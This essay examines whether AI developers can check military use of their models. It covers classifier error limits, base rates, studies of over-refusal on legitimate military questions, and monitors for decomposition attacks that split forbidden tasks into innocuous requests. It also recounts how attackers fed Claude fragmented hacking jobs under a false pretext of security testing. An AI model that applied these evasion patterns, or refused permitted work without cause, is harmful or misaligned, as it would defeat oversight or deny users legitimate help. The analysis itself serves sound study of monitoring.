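Chemical weapons are an exception, because "all lawful purposes" doesn't include making them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans them for every member state, including the United States, and the Biological Weapons Convention does the same for biological weapons. A defence ministry may still study nerve agents to protect its soldiers, and many of its questions would be the same as a weapons programme's. The chemical treaty's drafters faced the same difficulty with the chemicals.

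The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, calls this rule the *general purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

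OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that police may use tear gas against rioters, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if an army uses it as a method of warfare. This purpose-based rule also covers chemicals that appear on no list, including those not yet invented, and still permits ordinary industrial uses.

The definition mentions types and quantities because a government can lie about its purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's treaty authority (NACWC), describes them as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent. The rules are stricter for Schedule 1 chemicals, which include ricin. States may transfer these to each other only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* gives a ceiling of one tonne.

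Inspectors can therefore compare what a state says with things they can count and visit. A model's record has weaker equivalents.

| Evidence under the treaty | What inspectors learn from it | Nearest equivalent in a model's record |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chemical | Whether the substance suits the stated purpose | The subject of the question, which is often just as clear |
| Quantity | Whether there is far more than the purpose requires | The number of questions, which is a poor guide |
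| Declarations | What the state claims to be doing at a site | The user's stated reason, if there is one |
| Site visits | Whether equipment and stocks match the claim | None |
| Munitions | Whether someone "specifically designed" a device to release poison | A design document, if the user pasted one in |

The most serious loss is probably that quantity no longer helps distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. A laboratory needs very little nerve agent to test gas masks, while a state needs a great deal to fight with, which takes up room and requires a factory. But a weapons programme needs the answer to a question only once and can then copy it freely, so its record of using a language model may be no longer than the laboratory's.

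Declarations would be easier to imitate. OpenAI's exceptions apply "only to the approved partner, use, and conditions", so there should be a document describing what each partner is meant to do. An assessor could compare the traffic with that document. If a team approved to develop an antidote asked how to fill artillery shells, the mismatch would be obvious. But a team approved to test gas masks has good reason to ask which agents get through them, and an assessor would have to visit the laboratory to find out what the team did with the answer.

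## Scoring messages with classifiers, one at a time and in bulk

OpenAI says that running and updating classifiers will help it verify that the Pentagon stays within its limits. A monitor can flag every message its classifier scores above a chosen threshold. Better software can improve the scores, but no software can separate two kinds of message that look exactly alike. If they look only partly alike, a statistical formula gives the fewest mistakes any classifier could make.

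### The fewest mistakes possible

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the classifier gets a message drawn at random from forbidden use. If it lands tails, the message comes from permitted use. The classifier has to say which it got. Write P for the distribution of forbidden messages, meaning everything a forbidden user might send and how probable each message is, and Q for the distribution of permitted ones. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27*, the best possible classifier has this error rate:

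lowest error rate = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the *total variation distance* between P and Q. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no message in common. It equals the highest value of recall minus false-positive rate that any rule for flagging messages can achieve.

A classifier errs by missing forbidden messages, at a rate of 1 minus its recall, and by flagging permitted ones, at its false-positive rate. If a fair coin decides whether each message is forbidden or permitted, the classifier's error rate is the average of those two rates, or (1 − (recall − false-positive rate)) / 2. The best classifier therefore has the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate, and that gap is TV. This classifier flags each message that is more probable under P than under Q.

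- **TV of 0.** The lowest error rate is 50%, so the best classifier does no better than the coin. The background check on Peter Novak and the attempt to discredit him are like this if officers send the same requests, equally often, for both purposes.
- **TV of 0.1.** The lowest error rate is 45%. This is what happens if one forbidden message in ten contains something that no permitted message does, such as a protest slogan, and the other nine look like permitted work. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of permitted messages could then catch at most 11% of forbidden ones.
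- **TV of 0.9.** The lowest error rate is 5%. The nuclear classifier did about this well on its artificial test prompts.

Nobody has published the total variation distance (TV) between forbidden and permitted messages in military traffic. A classifier's results give only a lower bound on TV, because a better classifier might find differences that the current one misses. Once a classifier has found all the differences, it can improve only with more information, such as the user's job or the court order that authorises a search.

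Real filters may also fall short of the formula because their computing time is limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The result assumes that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists, and the researchers acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived. It therefore rules out a general guarantee that such filters work, but doesn't show that any particular filter fails.

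### When forbidden messages are rare

With a fair coin, half the messages are forbidden. In real traffic the *base rate*, the share of all use that is forbidden, is presumably far lower. Suppose staff on a military network send 1,000,000 messages in a month and 100 of them break a limit. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which would be very good, flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted messages, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

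| Forbidden messages in a million | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Reducing the false-positive rate would help much more than raising recall to 100%, which would add only five true flags to the first row. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly argues that the false-alarm rate is what limits software that looks for hackers.

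An assessor doesn't know which row of the table applies. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception such as fraudulent calls, recommends reporting the share of flags that are correct for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. A military monitor could do the same by checking only requests that involve, say, purchased location data. This would raise the base rate among the messages checked, but the monitor would miss any breach elsewhere.

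Even the 10,094 monthly flags in the first row could be reviewed by hand. If a reviewer with the right clearance can read 100 flags a day, five reviewers would need about 20 working days. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one reviewer could review the month's flags in 11. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that, in practice, operators work out how many flags their staff can review, then adjust the threshold on harmless traffic until the monitor produces about that many. Benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of correct flags on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in use.

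The same paper points out that a classifier's scores often take only a few values, which could be a serious problem for military work. If 3% of permitted messages get the top score, no threshold can reduce the false-positive rate below 3% without switching the monitor off. A public chatbot might seldom receive permitted messages that get the top score, but a unit that plans air strikes could send them all day.

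Reviewers also need some way to tell true flags from false ones. The government has faced the same problem when using polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supported. A threshold that caught eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold that failed only 39 loyal employees would let eight of the spies pass.

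According to the National Research Council, doctors occasionally screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but only when the test is much better than a polygraph or a more accurate follow-up test exists. The polygraph had no such follow-up. For a usage limit, having a person reread the flagged message is a poor follow-up, because the formula applies to human readers too. A better one would be to ask the user's commander for the deciding fact, for example by requesting the order that authorised a search. In the first row, this would mean about 10,000 enquiries a month to find 95 breaches, and the military would have to agree to answer them.

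A monitor might still deter people. The council thought polygraph screening probably had some value as a deterrent because employees believed in it, though nobody should rely on it to detect spies. It also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead officials to relax other precautions. Officials could also relax them if they took OpenAI's word "verify" literally.

### How models treat permitted military requests

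The arithmetic depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which no developer has published for military text. Two studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence by measuring how often language models refuse legitimate military questions. A model that refuses such a question treats a permitted message as forbidden, much as a classifier does when it wrongly flags one.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 general models and three military ones on 221 questions written by U.S. Army veterans, mainly by one who had spent 20 years in the special forces. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to be refused. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another language model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that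 the tested model lacked the information.

The general models refused between 25.8% of the questions (DeepSeek R1) and 98.2% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite), with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 95.2%. Tuning a model for military work didn't necessarily reduce refusals. One military model, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7%, almost exactly as many as the original. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and returned nothing for another 12.8%, probably because a separate safety filter had stopped the reply. Those blank replies are the closest thing in the study to a classifier's false positives.

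The researchers also got false positives when they left out the phrase search and relied on the judging model alone, which often marked complete answers as refusals or deflections. They found that the violent content typically triggered the judge's own safety training, causing it to misinterpret its task. A monitor that uses a language model to read military traffic could fail in the same way.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, and they conclude that the armed forces need purpose-built models, so their results favor their employer's business. The refusals they report are still easy to believe, because developers trained most of these models to serve the public and forbid the public to use them for weapons work.

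Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *ARMOR 2025*. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and put them to 21 models. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions, and most models refused none.

Both teams tested some of the same models. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the questions in *ARMOR 2025*. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the veterans' questions, the lowest rate among the general models, and 1.3% of those in *ARMOR 2025*, the second-highest rate in that study.

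The main reason is how the teams chose their questions. The veterans looked for questions that models would refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed violence from theirs by hand so that wording alone would not set off a safety filter. One of their questions describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians and asks which legal constraint applies. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. A model can answer by knowing the rule and picking a letter, without helping anyone carry out the attack. Even so, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the few refusals.

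Neither set of questions resembles a normal day's traffic, so neither rate applies directly to the base-rate calculation. But the two rates do show that false positives depend heavily on what users are doing. If 2% of a million messages are like the veterans' questions and a classifier flags half of those, it produces 10,000 false flags, as many as in the first row of the table, even if it makes no mistakes on the other 98%.

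Both studies also tested only permitted requests, so they can't show how well the models tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. To measure that, researchers would need to pair each permitted request with a forbidden one from the same kind of work.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Refusals on this scale would make a model useless to a targeting staff, so the Pentagon has good reason to want fewer. Evidence that it asked for this came out through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document, labelled P00003, under which the company was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other things. The document defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

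OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman said the document seemed to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had asked only for final contracts, and the Pentagon had marked none of the papers as drafts. Another paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew this hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the section's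 text. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in an unrelated copyright case.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. Both accounts are consistent with the Pentagon having proposed the phrase. They differ only on whether OpenAI accepted it, which publishing the final clause would settle.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards, but it could also describe a model that answers nearly everything under a strict monitor. A monitor can flag a message without blocking it, as the safeguard in Claude Gov did when it recorded a risk score for each prompt. This arrangement may suit soldiers who need answers without delay. But catching forbidden uses would then depend entirely on the monitor, and somebody would have to read its flags.

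### Does scale make surveillance easier to catch?

Mass surveillance usually takes many messages, which gives a monitor many chances to notice it. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak used this point to defend OpenAI's deal. He accepted that no set of safeguards is perfect, but argued that for mass surveillance "it does not need to be perfect to prevent it". If the script sends the Novak request for each of 40,000 Americans who were near a protest, a classifier that flags only one in 1,000 of those requests is still likely to raise about 40 flags.

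The argument fails if each request is indistinguishable from ordinary data analysis and the requests are objectionable only in aggregate. If the classifier flags 1% of such requests, the script gets about 400 flags, and so does a personnel office vetting 40,000 recruits. You can't tell from the number of flags which of them is spying on protesters.

Which argument holds depends on whether TV is exactly zero or just small. Carnegie Mellon University's notes show that if P and Q differ at all, the lowest possible error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of independent messages grows. If P and Q are identical, it stays at 50% however many messages there are.

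Suppose the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and the classifier has 11% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If each message is equally likely to be forbidden or permitted, the classifier is wrong on 45% of them. It flags 1.0% of messages in an office that does only permitted work and 1.5% in an office where 5% of messages are forbidden. An assessor wants to tell these two offices apart, with a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the first and a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the second.

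Factories face the same problem when they check whether too many of their products are defective. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the American standards agency, gives a formula for the number of items to inspect:

N = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is 0.010, p₁ is 0.015, and z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645, the value for a one-sided 5% chance of error. The formula gives about 5,290 messages, or about 5,490 with the small correction that NIST cites. In 5,290 messages, the innocent office would get about 53 flags on average and the guilty one about 79, so the assessor would raise the alarm at 65 flags.

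This strongly supports Barak. If 100 people in an office each send 20 messages a day, they produce enough traffic in less than three days for a classifier that is nearly useless on one message to become quite reliable. A small office that sends 200 messages a week would need about half a year.

The messages have to be independent, however. If a script sends one request 40,000 times with different names, the scores will tend to be similar, so the assessor learns little more from the whole batch than from the first message. If messages came in groups of 20 and the classifier always flagged a whole group or none of it, the assessor would need 20 times as many messages, or about 106,000.

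Scoring messages in bulk also helps only when the rule limits the scale of an activity. Tracking one organiser's phone for a year would probably breach OpenAI's amended clause on surveillance, but it might take only a handful of messages. A single unapproved strike could also take only a few.

### When permitted offices differ

The figure of 5,290 messages assumes the assessor knows that an innocent office would have a flag rate of 1.0%. But the rate depends on the office's work. Without breaking any limit, an office that schedules maintenance might have a flag rate of 0.5% and one that studies extremist groups might have 3%, so an office at 1.5% would look unremarkable.

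Even with a million independent messages, which would let the assessor measure the office's flag rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, the assessor would still not know whether the rate was 1.5% because of forbidden use or because the office normally handles alarming material.

Suppose that the flag rates of permitted offices are spread evenly between 0.5% and 3%, and that forbidden use raises an office's rate by half a percentage point. Rates at offices with forbidden use then run from 1.0% to 3.5%. The two ranges overlap so much that the TV between the two distributions is only 0.2. By the error formula, an assessor who measured every rate perfectly would still be wrong at least 40% of the time at even odds.

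The error would fall back to 5% only if forbidden use added 2.25 points to the office's flag rate, which with this classifier would require nearly a quarter of the office's messages to be forbidden. An office whose messages were all forbidden would be easy to catch, because its flag rate would be 11%, far above the permitted range. But with a weaker classifier that had 2% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, even that office would have a flag rate of 2% and look normal.

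Barak's argument therefore holds for surveillance that makes up most of an office's traffic and leaves some trace in the wording of the messages. It is much weaker for a side project in a busy office, or for a programme whose requests look like those of a vetting department.

An assessor could narrow the range by comparing similar offices. OpenAI has done something like this by excluding the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now. Barak wrote that those agencies have the most sensitive workloads and that it is best to start with easier cases. If the exclusion holds, it removes many of the offices whose permitted work most resembles surveillance.

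An assessor can also compare an office's flag rate with its own past rate. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% with the same error rates takes about 10,700 messages from before the rise and as many from after it, because the assessor has to estimate both rates. But the flag rate can also jump when a war starts, a new team arrives or the developer updates the classifier. And if an office has used the model for surveillance since its first day, its flag rate may never change.

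### Who could supply a baseline for classified work

Before flag rates can be used, somebody has to establish what permitted work looks like in each kind of office. OpenAI is better placed than most developers to try, because it operates the classifiers itself and can presumably count the flags. But it can't learn from the count which offices are doing only permitted work.

OpenAI's cleared staff might learn why a planning staff's messages mention so many addresses if they work alongside it. Contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) allow the company to place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run operations. However, the contract describes the engineers' job as helping government employees use the system, so they would depend on the office's goodwill and would not be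 ideal inspectors of it.

The government blacked out the same contract's entire "System Oversight" section, which might specify who checks what. None of the documents released for xAI or Google contains such a section. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

When the military or a contractor runs the model, the developer can't count the messages a classifier flags. Only the operator could work out an office's flag rate or judge what rate is normal for it. The Intercept reported that Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

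The Pentagon could supply the baseline. Its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI let the companies receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on operations. They also provide for tabletop exercises, in which company engineers and military staff act out realistic situations. Exercises would be particularly useful because the participants know the purpose of each request. The organisers could include some forbidden tasks, such as picking out protesters from location data, and measure recall and the false-positive rate on the same kind of work. The results might not hold in a real war, when people write more hurriedly and about different things.

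A baseline from the Pentagon would also depend on the honesty of the customer it is meant to check. If officials certified an office as innocent when it was watching Americans, the flags on its messages would raise the rate that counts as normal, and other offices doing the same would be harder to spot.

Khlaaf argued that the public needs independent assessment of the companies' forecasts of their own risks, not just the companies' word. The case for independence is at least as strong here. The National Research Council, in its polygraph report, wanted much of the research on detecting deception to go to an organisation with no operational responsibility for detecting it and no commitment to any technique. A comparable body for language models would need security clearances and the power to visit randomly chosen offices, look at their orders and legal authorities, and decide whether their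 work was permitted. It could then give the developer a range of flag rates for each type of office without revealing what any office was working on.

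## Forbidden tasks split into innocuous parts

Counting the flags on an office's traffic works only if some of its messages look at least slightly suspicious. A user can also reach a forbidden result through requests that no classifier would flag, because each covers only a small piece of the job. *Task splitting* means dividing one task into requests that each look harmless. Research papers call it decomposition, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a formal definition. Write h for a forbidden goal and q₁ to qₖ for the requests:

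q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single one does.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early description of this problem, which they called "mosaic prompts". A filter can check whether each text is acceptable, but not what larger thing it will become part of, because the user may have asked for the other pieces in separate conversations. They credit Isaac Asimov with the same idea. In his fiction, robots that may not harm people each do something that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

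They also saw a practical limit, since the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help from the model. They concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, and not expect a cleverer filter to solve it. Later researchers have tried *stateful monitors*, which use earlier requests, and sometimes requests from other accounts, to assess a new one.

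### Hiding a task and sharing it out

The definition does not mention intent. Military staffs split nearly every task, mostly for reasons unrelated to hiding it. In the American targeting process, one group of analysts locates a radar, another checks the site against the no-strike list, and specialists estimate the harm to civilians. Officials also divide classified programmes into *compartments*, and someone admitted to one may not know what the others contain. An analyst could translate intercepted messages without learning what the translations were for.

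Requests from people with nothing to hide are easier to connect, because these people use the project's name, paste in the same file numbers and log in under their own accounts. But splitting a task is not evidence of wrongdoing in an office where all the permitted work is split too. Questioning the user may not help either, because a staff member, unlike someone who splits a task deliberately, may not know the goal. The only person who knows it may be a colonel who assigned the parts at a meeting and has never used the model.

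Unlike the colonel, an AI agent that divides a task among several others leaves an assessor a record of every request it sent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore calls that record the natural place to watch.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

The simplest kind of memory covers a single conversation. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues split harmful tasks for AI agents into steps that seemed harmless, and had people check the results. Their *sequential monitor* is a language model that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives and estimates how likely it is that they will lead to something malicious. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the team found the monitor worked well even with cheap models. It was worse at recognizing attacks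 when unrelated harmless tasks came between the steps, as they would in a busy office.

The benchmark's own team, at the University of Oxford, built on those tasks and assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The main test of task splitting uses 1,165 of them. Of these, 582 are harmful, with a median of seven requests each, and 583 are harmless counterparts. Many of the remaining transcripts involve prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction reaches the agent inside an email or web page.

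The team tried 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. It also checked whether each monitor's first flag was well timed, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and at message 68 it mails out stolen passwords, so a first flag between those messages counts as well timed. These are the results for five of the configurations, all using the same language model as the monitor.

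| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful splits flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that another model had picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Requests and tool outputs so far, with Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% |

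The timing scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose each monitor's best threshold using the same transcripts it scored the monitor on. When the team set the thresholds using separate transcripts, the timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. This matters most to a developer who wants to block breaches as they happen, because an early flag would interrupt work that has not yet broken any limit. An assessor who reads the record months later can tolerate an early flag, because it still leads them to the right conversation.

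The 78.4% result is probably the most revealing for military purposes. That monitor had no memory, so in many of these transcripts at least one of the supposedly innocuous parts must have looked harmful by itself. Splits made of routine staff requests would presumably be much harder to catch. A false-positive rate of 10% would also be unworkable where forbidden use is rare. In the splitting transcripts, a single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. The team warns that good scores don't show how a monitor would do against someone trying to evade it.

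A further test used transcripts in which the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful action. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these on most of the language models tested, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. They were partly reacting to how the conversation sounded, and conversations about air strikes sound alarming even when no one is breaking a limit.

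### Monitors that link conversations and accounts

A user can also spread the parts over several conversations. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested this with two plainly harmful goals, a kit for stealing passwords and a petrol bomb. They put the same requests to nine models in three ways. The models produced at least half of the required parts in 18.7% of attempts when all the requests came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. However, splitting the requests made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

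The monitor, Magnet, relies on experts to list the parts of each forbidden goal in advance. After every conversation, a language model checks what the assistant produced for those parts and adds any it finds to a running record for the user's account. Magnet flags the account once the record includes a set share of the parts for any one goal.

Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 cases. The first judged each conversation separately and had a recall of 44.6%. Magnet's recall was 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. The third monitor, which picked a user's 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations and judged them together, had a recall of 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across conversations, and Magnet's list added little in this test. The list also limits Magnet to goals that somebody has thought of in advance, and Magnet assumes that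 each user keeps to one account.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues dropped that last assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). Their monitor links different people's conversations in four steps.

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness.
2. Software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its subject, and places it in a group with similar conversations from any account.
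3. The group keeps its most suspicious conversations.
4. If the new request scores high, or several moderately suspicious conversations build up in the group, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

About 99% of requests never reach the last step, so most users notice no delay. The researchers tested the monitor on hacking tasks that one AI agent had divided among others. They hid these tasks in harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing assistants, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

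| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the figures in the table don't show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ between its two halves. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a more sensitive setting of the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks while wrongly flagging 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to wrongly flag 9.01% to catch as many attacks. Brown and colleagues conclude that the method helps but does not solve the problem. On a military network, harmless conversations would probably outnumber forbidden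 ones by far more than 100 to one.

The monitor in these tests could see only the agents that did the separate jobs, not the one coordinating them, and it still caught most of the attacks. An assessor who never sees the colonel's instructions might therefore still be able to connect the analysts' requests.

However, the monitor's false-positive rate could be far above 1.47% on requests from a military planning staff. The monitor looks for several accounts sending related and mildly suspicious requests. That pattern is unusual among people using a coding assistant but normal for a planning staff, where a dozen officers may ask about the same district all morning and some of their questions concern explosives.

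### How Anthropic joined the pieces in 2025

Investigators have also pieced together a real task that attackers had split up. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' software gave Claude separate technical jobs, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and investigators then took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as they identified them.

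Some of the evidence came from traffic patterns. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, faster than a human operator could have typed them. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which indicated that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for someone to read. The investigators also used Claude to work through the material.

Anthropic had advantages that an assessor of military use might lack. The traffic ran through its own service, so it could see the activity and trace the accounts. It could also contact the organisations under attack. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Even with all the requests viewed together, a genuine test might look much the same as the attack, but the owner of a network knows whether it hired anyone to test it. In domestic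 surveillance, the equivalent would be to ask the people under surveillance, but they usually don't know about it and no agency would want to tell them.

### Joining the parts and judging the whole

In all these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand which complete tasks were forbidden. Brown and colleagues told their monitor to treat exercises from hacking contests as forbidden, but noted that they were not claiming models should refuse such exercises in practice. They needed some rule, and this one made it clear whether each combined task was forbidden.

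*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) argues that detecting an attack across conversations "is meaningless without a reference policy". Each scenario in its benchmark belongs to one of seven imaginary assistants, such as a customer-support agent, and each assistant has a written list of what it may and may not do. The benchmark also reports false alarms separately for harmless cases that resemble attacks. It is small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, but a military version would need both the written lists and the separate reporting of false alarms. Breaches of a limit on "mass surveillance" would be harder to recognise in a transcript than breaches of the customer-support agent's rule against sharing credentials.

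Isak and Dressman deliberately designed Magnet to track what a user has obtained and ignore intent, since people can easily lie about it. This is sensible for a password-stealing kit, which few people have a good reason to own. An expert could write a similar list for surveillance: a person's identity, home address, movements, friends and foreign travel. But in the same statement that explained Anthropic's limits, Amodei wrote that the company supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, and analysts doing that work would collect every item on the list. Even if Magnet correctly detected that an office had assembled all five parts, an assessor would still not know whether the office had broken a limit.

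Suppose five analysts in a military security office each send a language model one request about 6,000 American shipyard workers, and all five parts are successfully joined.

| Analyst | Request | What it looks like alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Merge these three lists of workers and remove the duplicates." | Office work |
| B | "Match the names to these court and bankruptcy records." | A records check |
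| C | "List each person's foreign trips since 2020 from this travel file." | A travel audit |
| D | "Summarise these posts about contacts abroad." | A review of public posts |
| E | "Combine the files, score each person for risk and list the top 200." | A security ranking |

The assessor has every prompt, output and tool call. The analysts used the same file numbers throughout, so the assessor can follow the list from A to E and prove that the office scored 6,000 named Americans for risk, but two different histories are consistent with this record.

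- The workers have applied for security clearances and signed forms agreeing to the checks. This is permitted, like the background check on Peter Novak.
- The workers signed a petition against arms shipments, and an officer wants to know which of them to put under pressure. This is forbidden.

Whether this use of the model is forbidden depends on whether the workers agreed and why somebody chose them. The consent forms, if they exist, are in a personnel system. The officer who drew up the list never used the model and told the analysts only that the job was urgent. D's file might have revealed the purpose if it had included posts about the petition, but another program had already removed everything except the posts about contacts abroad. Even if all five analysts answered the assessor's questions honestly, their answers would not show whether the use is forbidden.

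Looking at requests together helps identify forbidden use in one kind of case but not the other. A request for a company's login page is weak evidence about the user, and so is a request for a password-reset email. Someone who asks for both, with the same company's name on them, is much more likely to be a thief. The total variation distance between forbidden and permitted use is close to 0 for each request alone and much higher for the pair. In the case of the shipyard workers, the distance is 0 for each of the five requests and for all five together, provided that an office vetting applicants would have sent the same requests.

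A theorem that Azarafrooz uses for another purpose makes this precise. The *data processing inequality* applies to a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. It says that no later stage can contain more information about the start of the chain than an earlier stage does. Azarafrooz uses it to argue that monitors should read prompts and not the logs of what happened afterwards, because the prompts are closer to the attacker's goal. It also limits what anyone can do with the prompts. Let D be the deciding fact, R the five requests and J the file that the assessor makes by joining them:

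I(D; J) ≤ I(D; R)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the requests contain no information about whether the workers agreed, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too, however good the software for joining requests is.

Joining the five unremarkable requests is still worth doing, because the assessor then knows to ask for the consent forms of 6,000 people on a particular list. Checking a small sample could reveal a problem. If nobody had signed, the first form requested would be missing. If an officer had added 60 petitioners to a genuine list of applicants, the assessor would have to check about 290 randomly chosen forms for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the military produces the forms and that they are real.

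### Where the parts cannot be joined

The assessor would never see all the parts of many split tasks, partly because people use more than one developer's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that malicious users may turn to different models at different points in their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the part of the espionage campaign that used Claude. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026, and one of its offices might split a task between developers' models simply because one model is better at translation and another at reading tables.

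If the shipyard office had picked one of three developers' models at random for each of its five requests, there would be about a 1.2% chance (3 × (1/3)⁵) that one developer received all five, and about a 13.6% chance that one received at least four. A monitor like Magnet, set to flag anyone who requested four of the five parts, would therefore miss the task about six times in seven, even if it recognised every part it saw. Isak and Dressman leave the problem of tasks split across several companies' models to future work. The developers could pool their records, but they are competitors and the material may be secret. The Pentagon could link the requests more easily, since it is the customer in every case.

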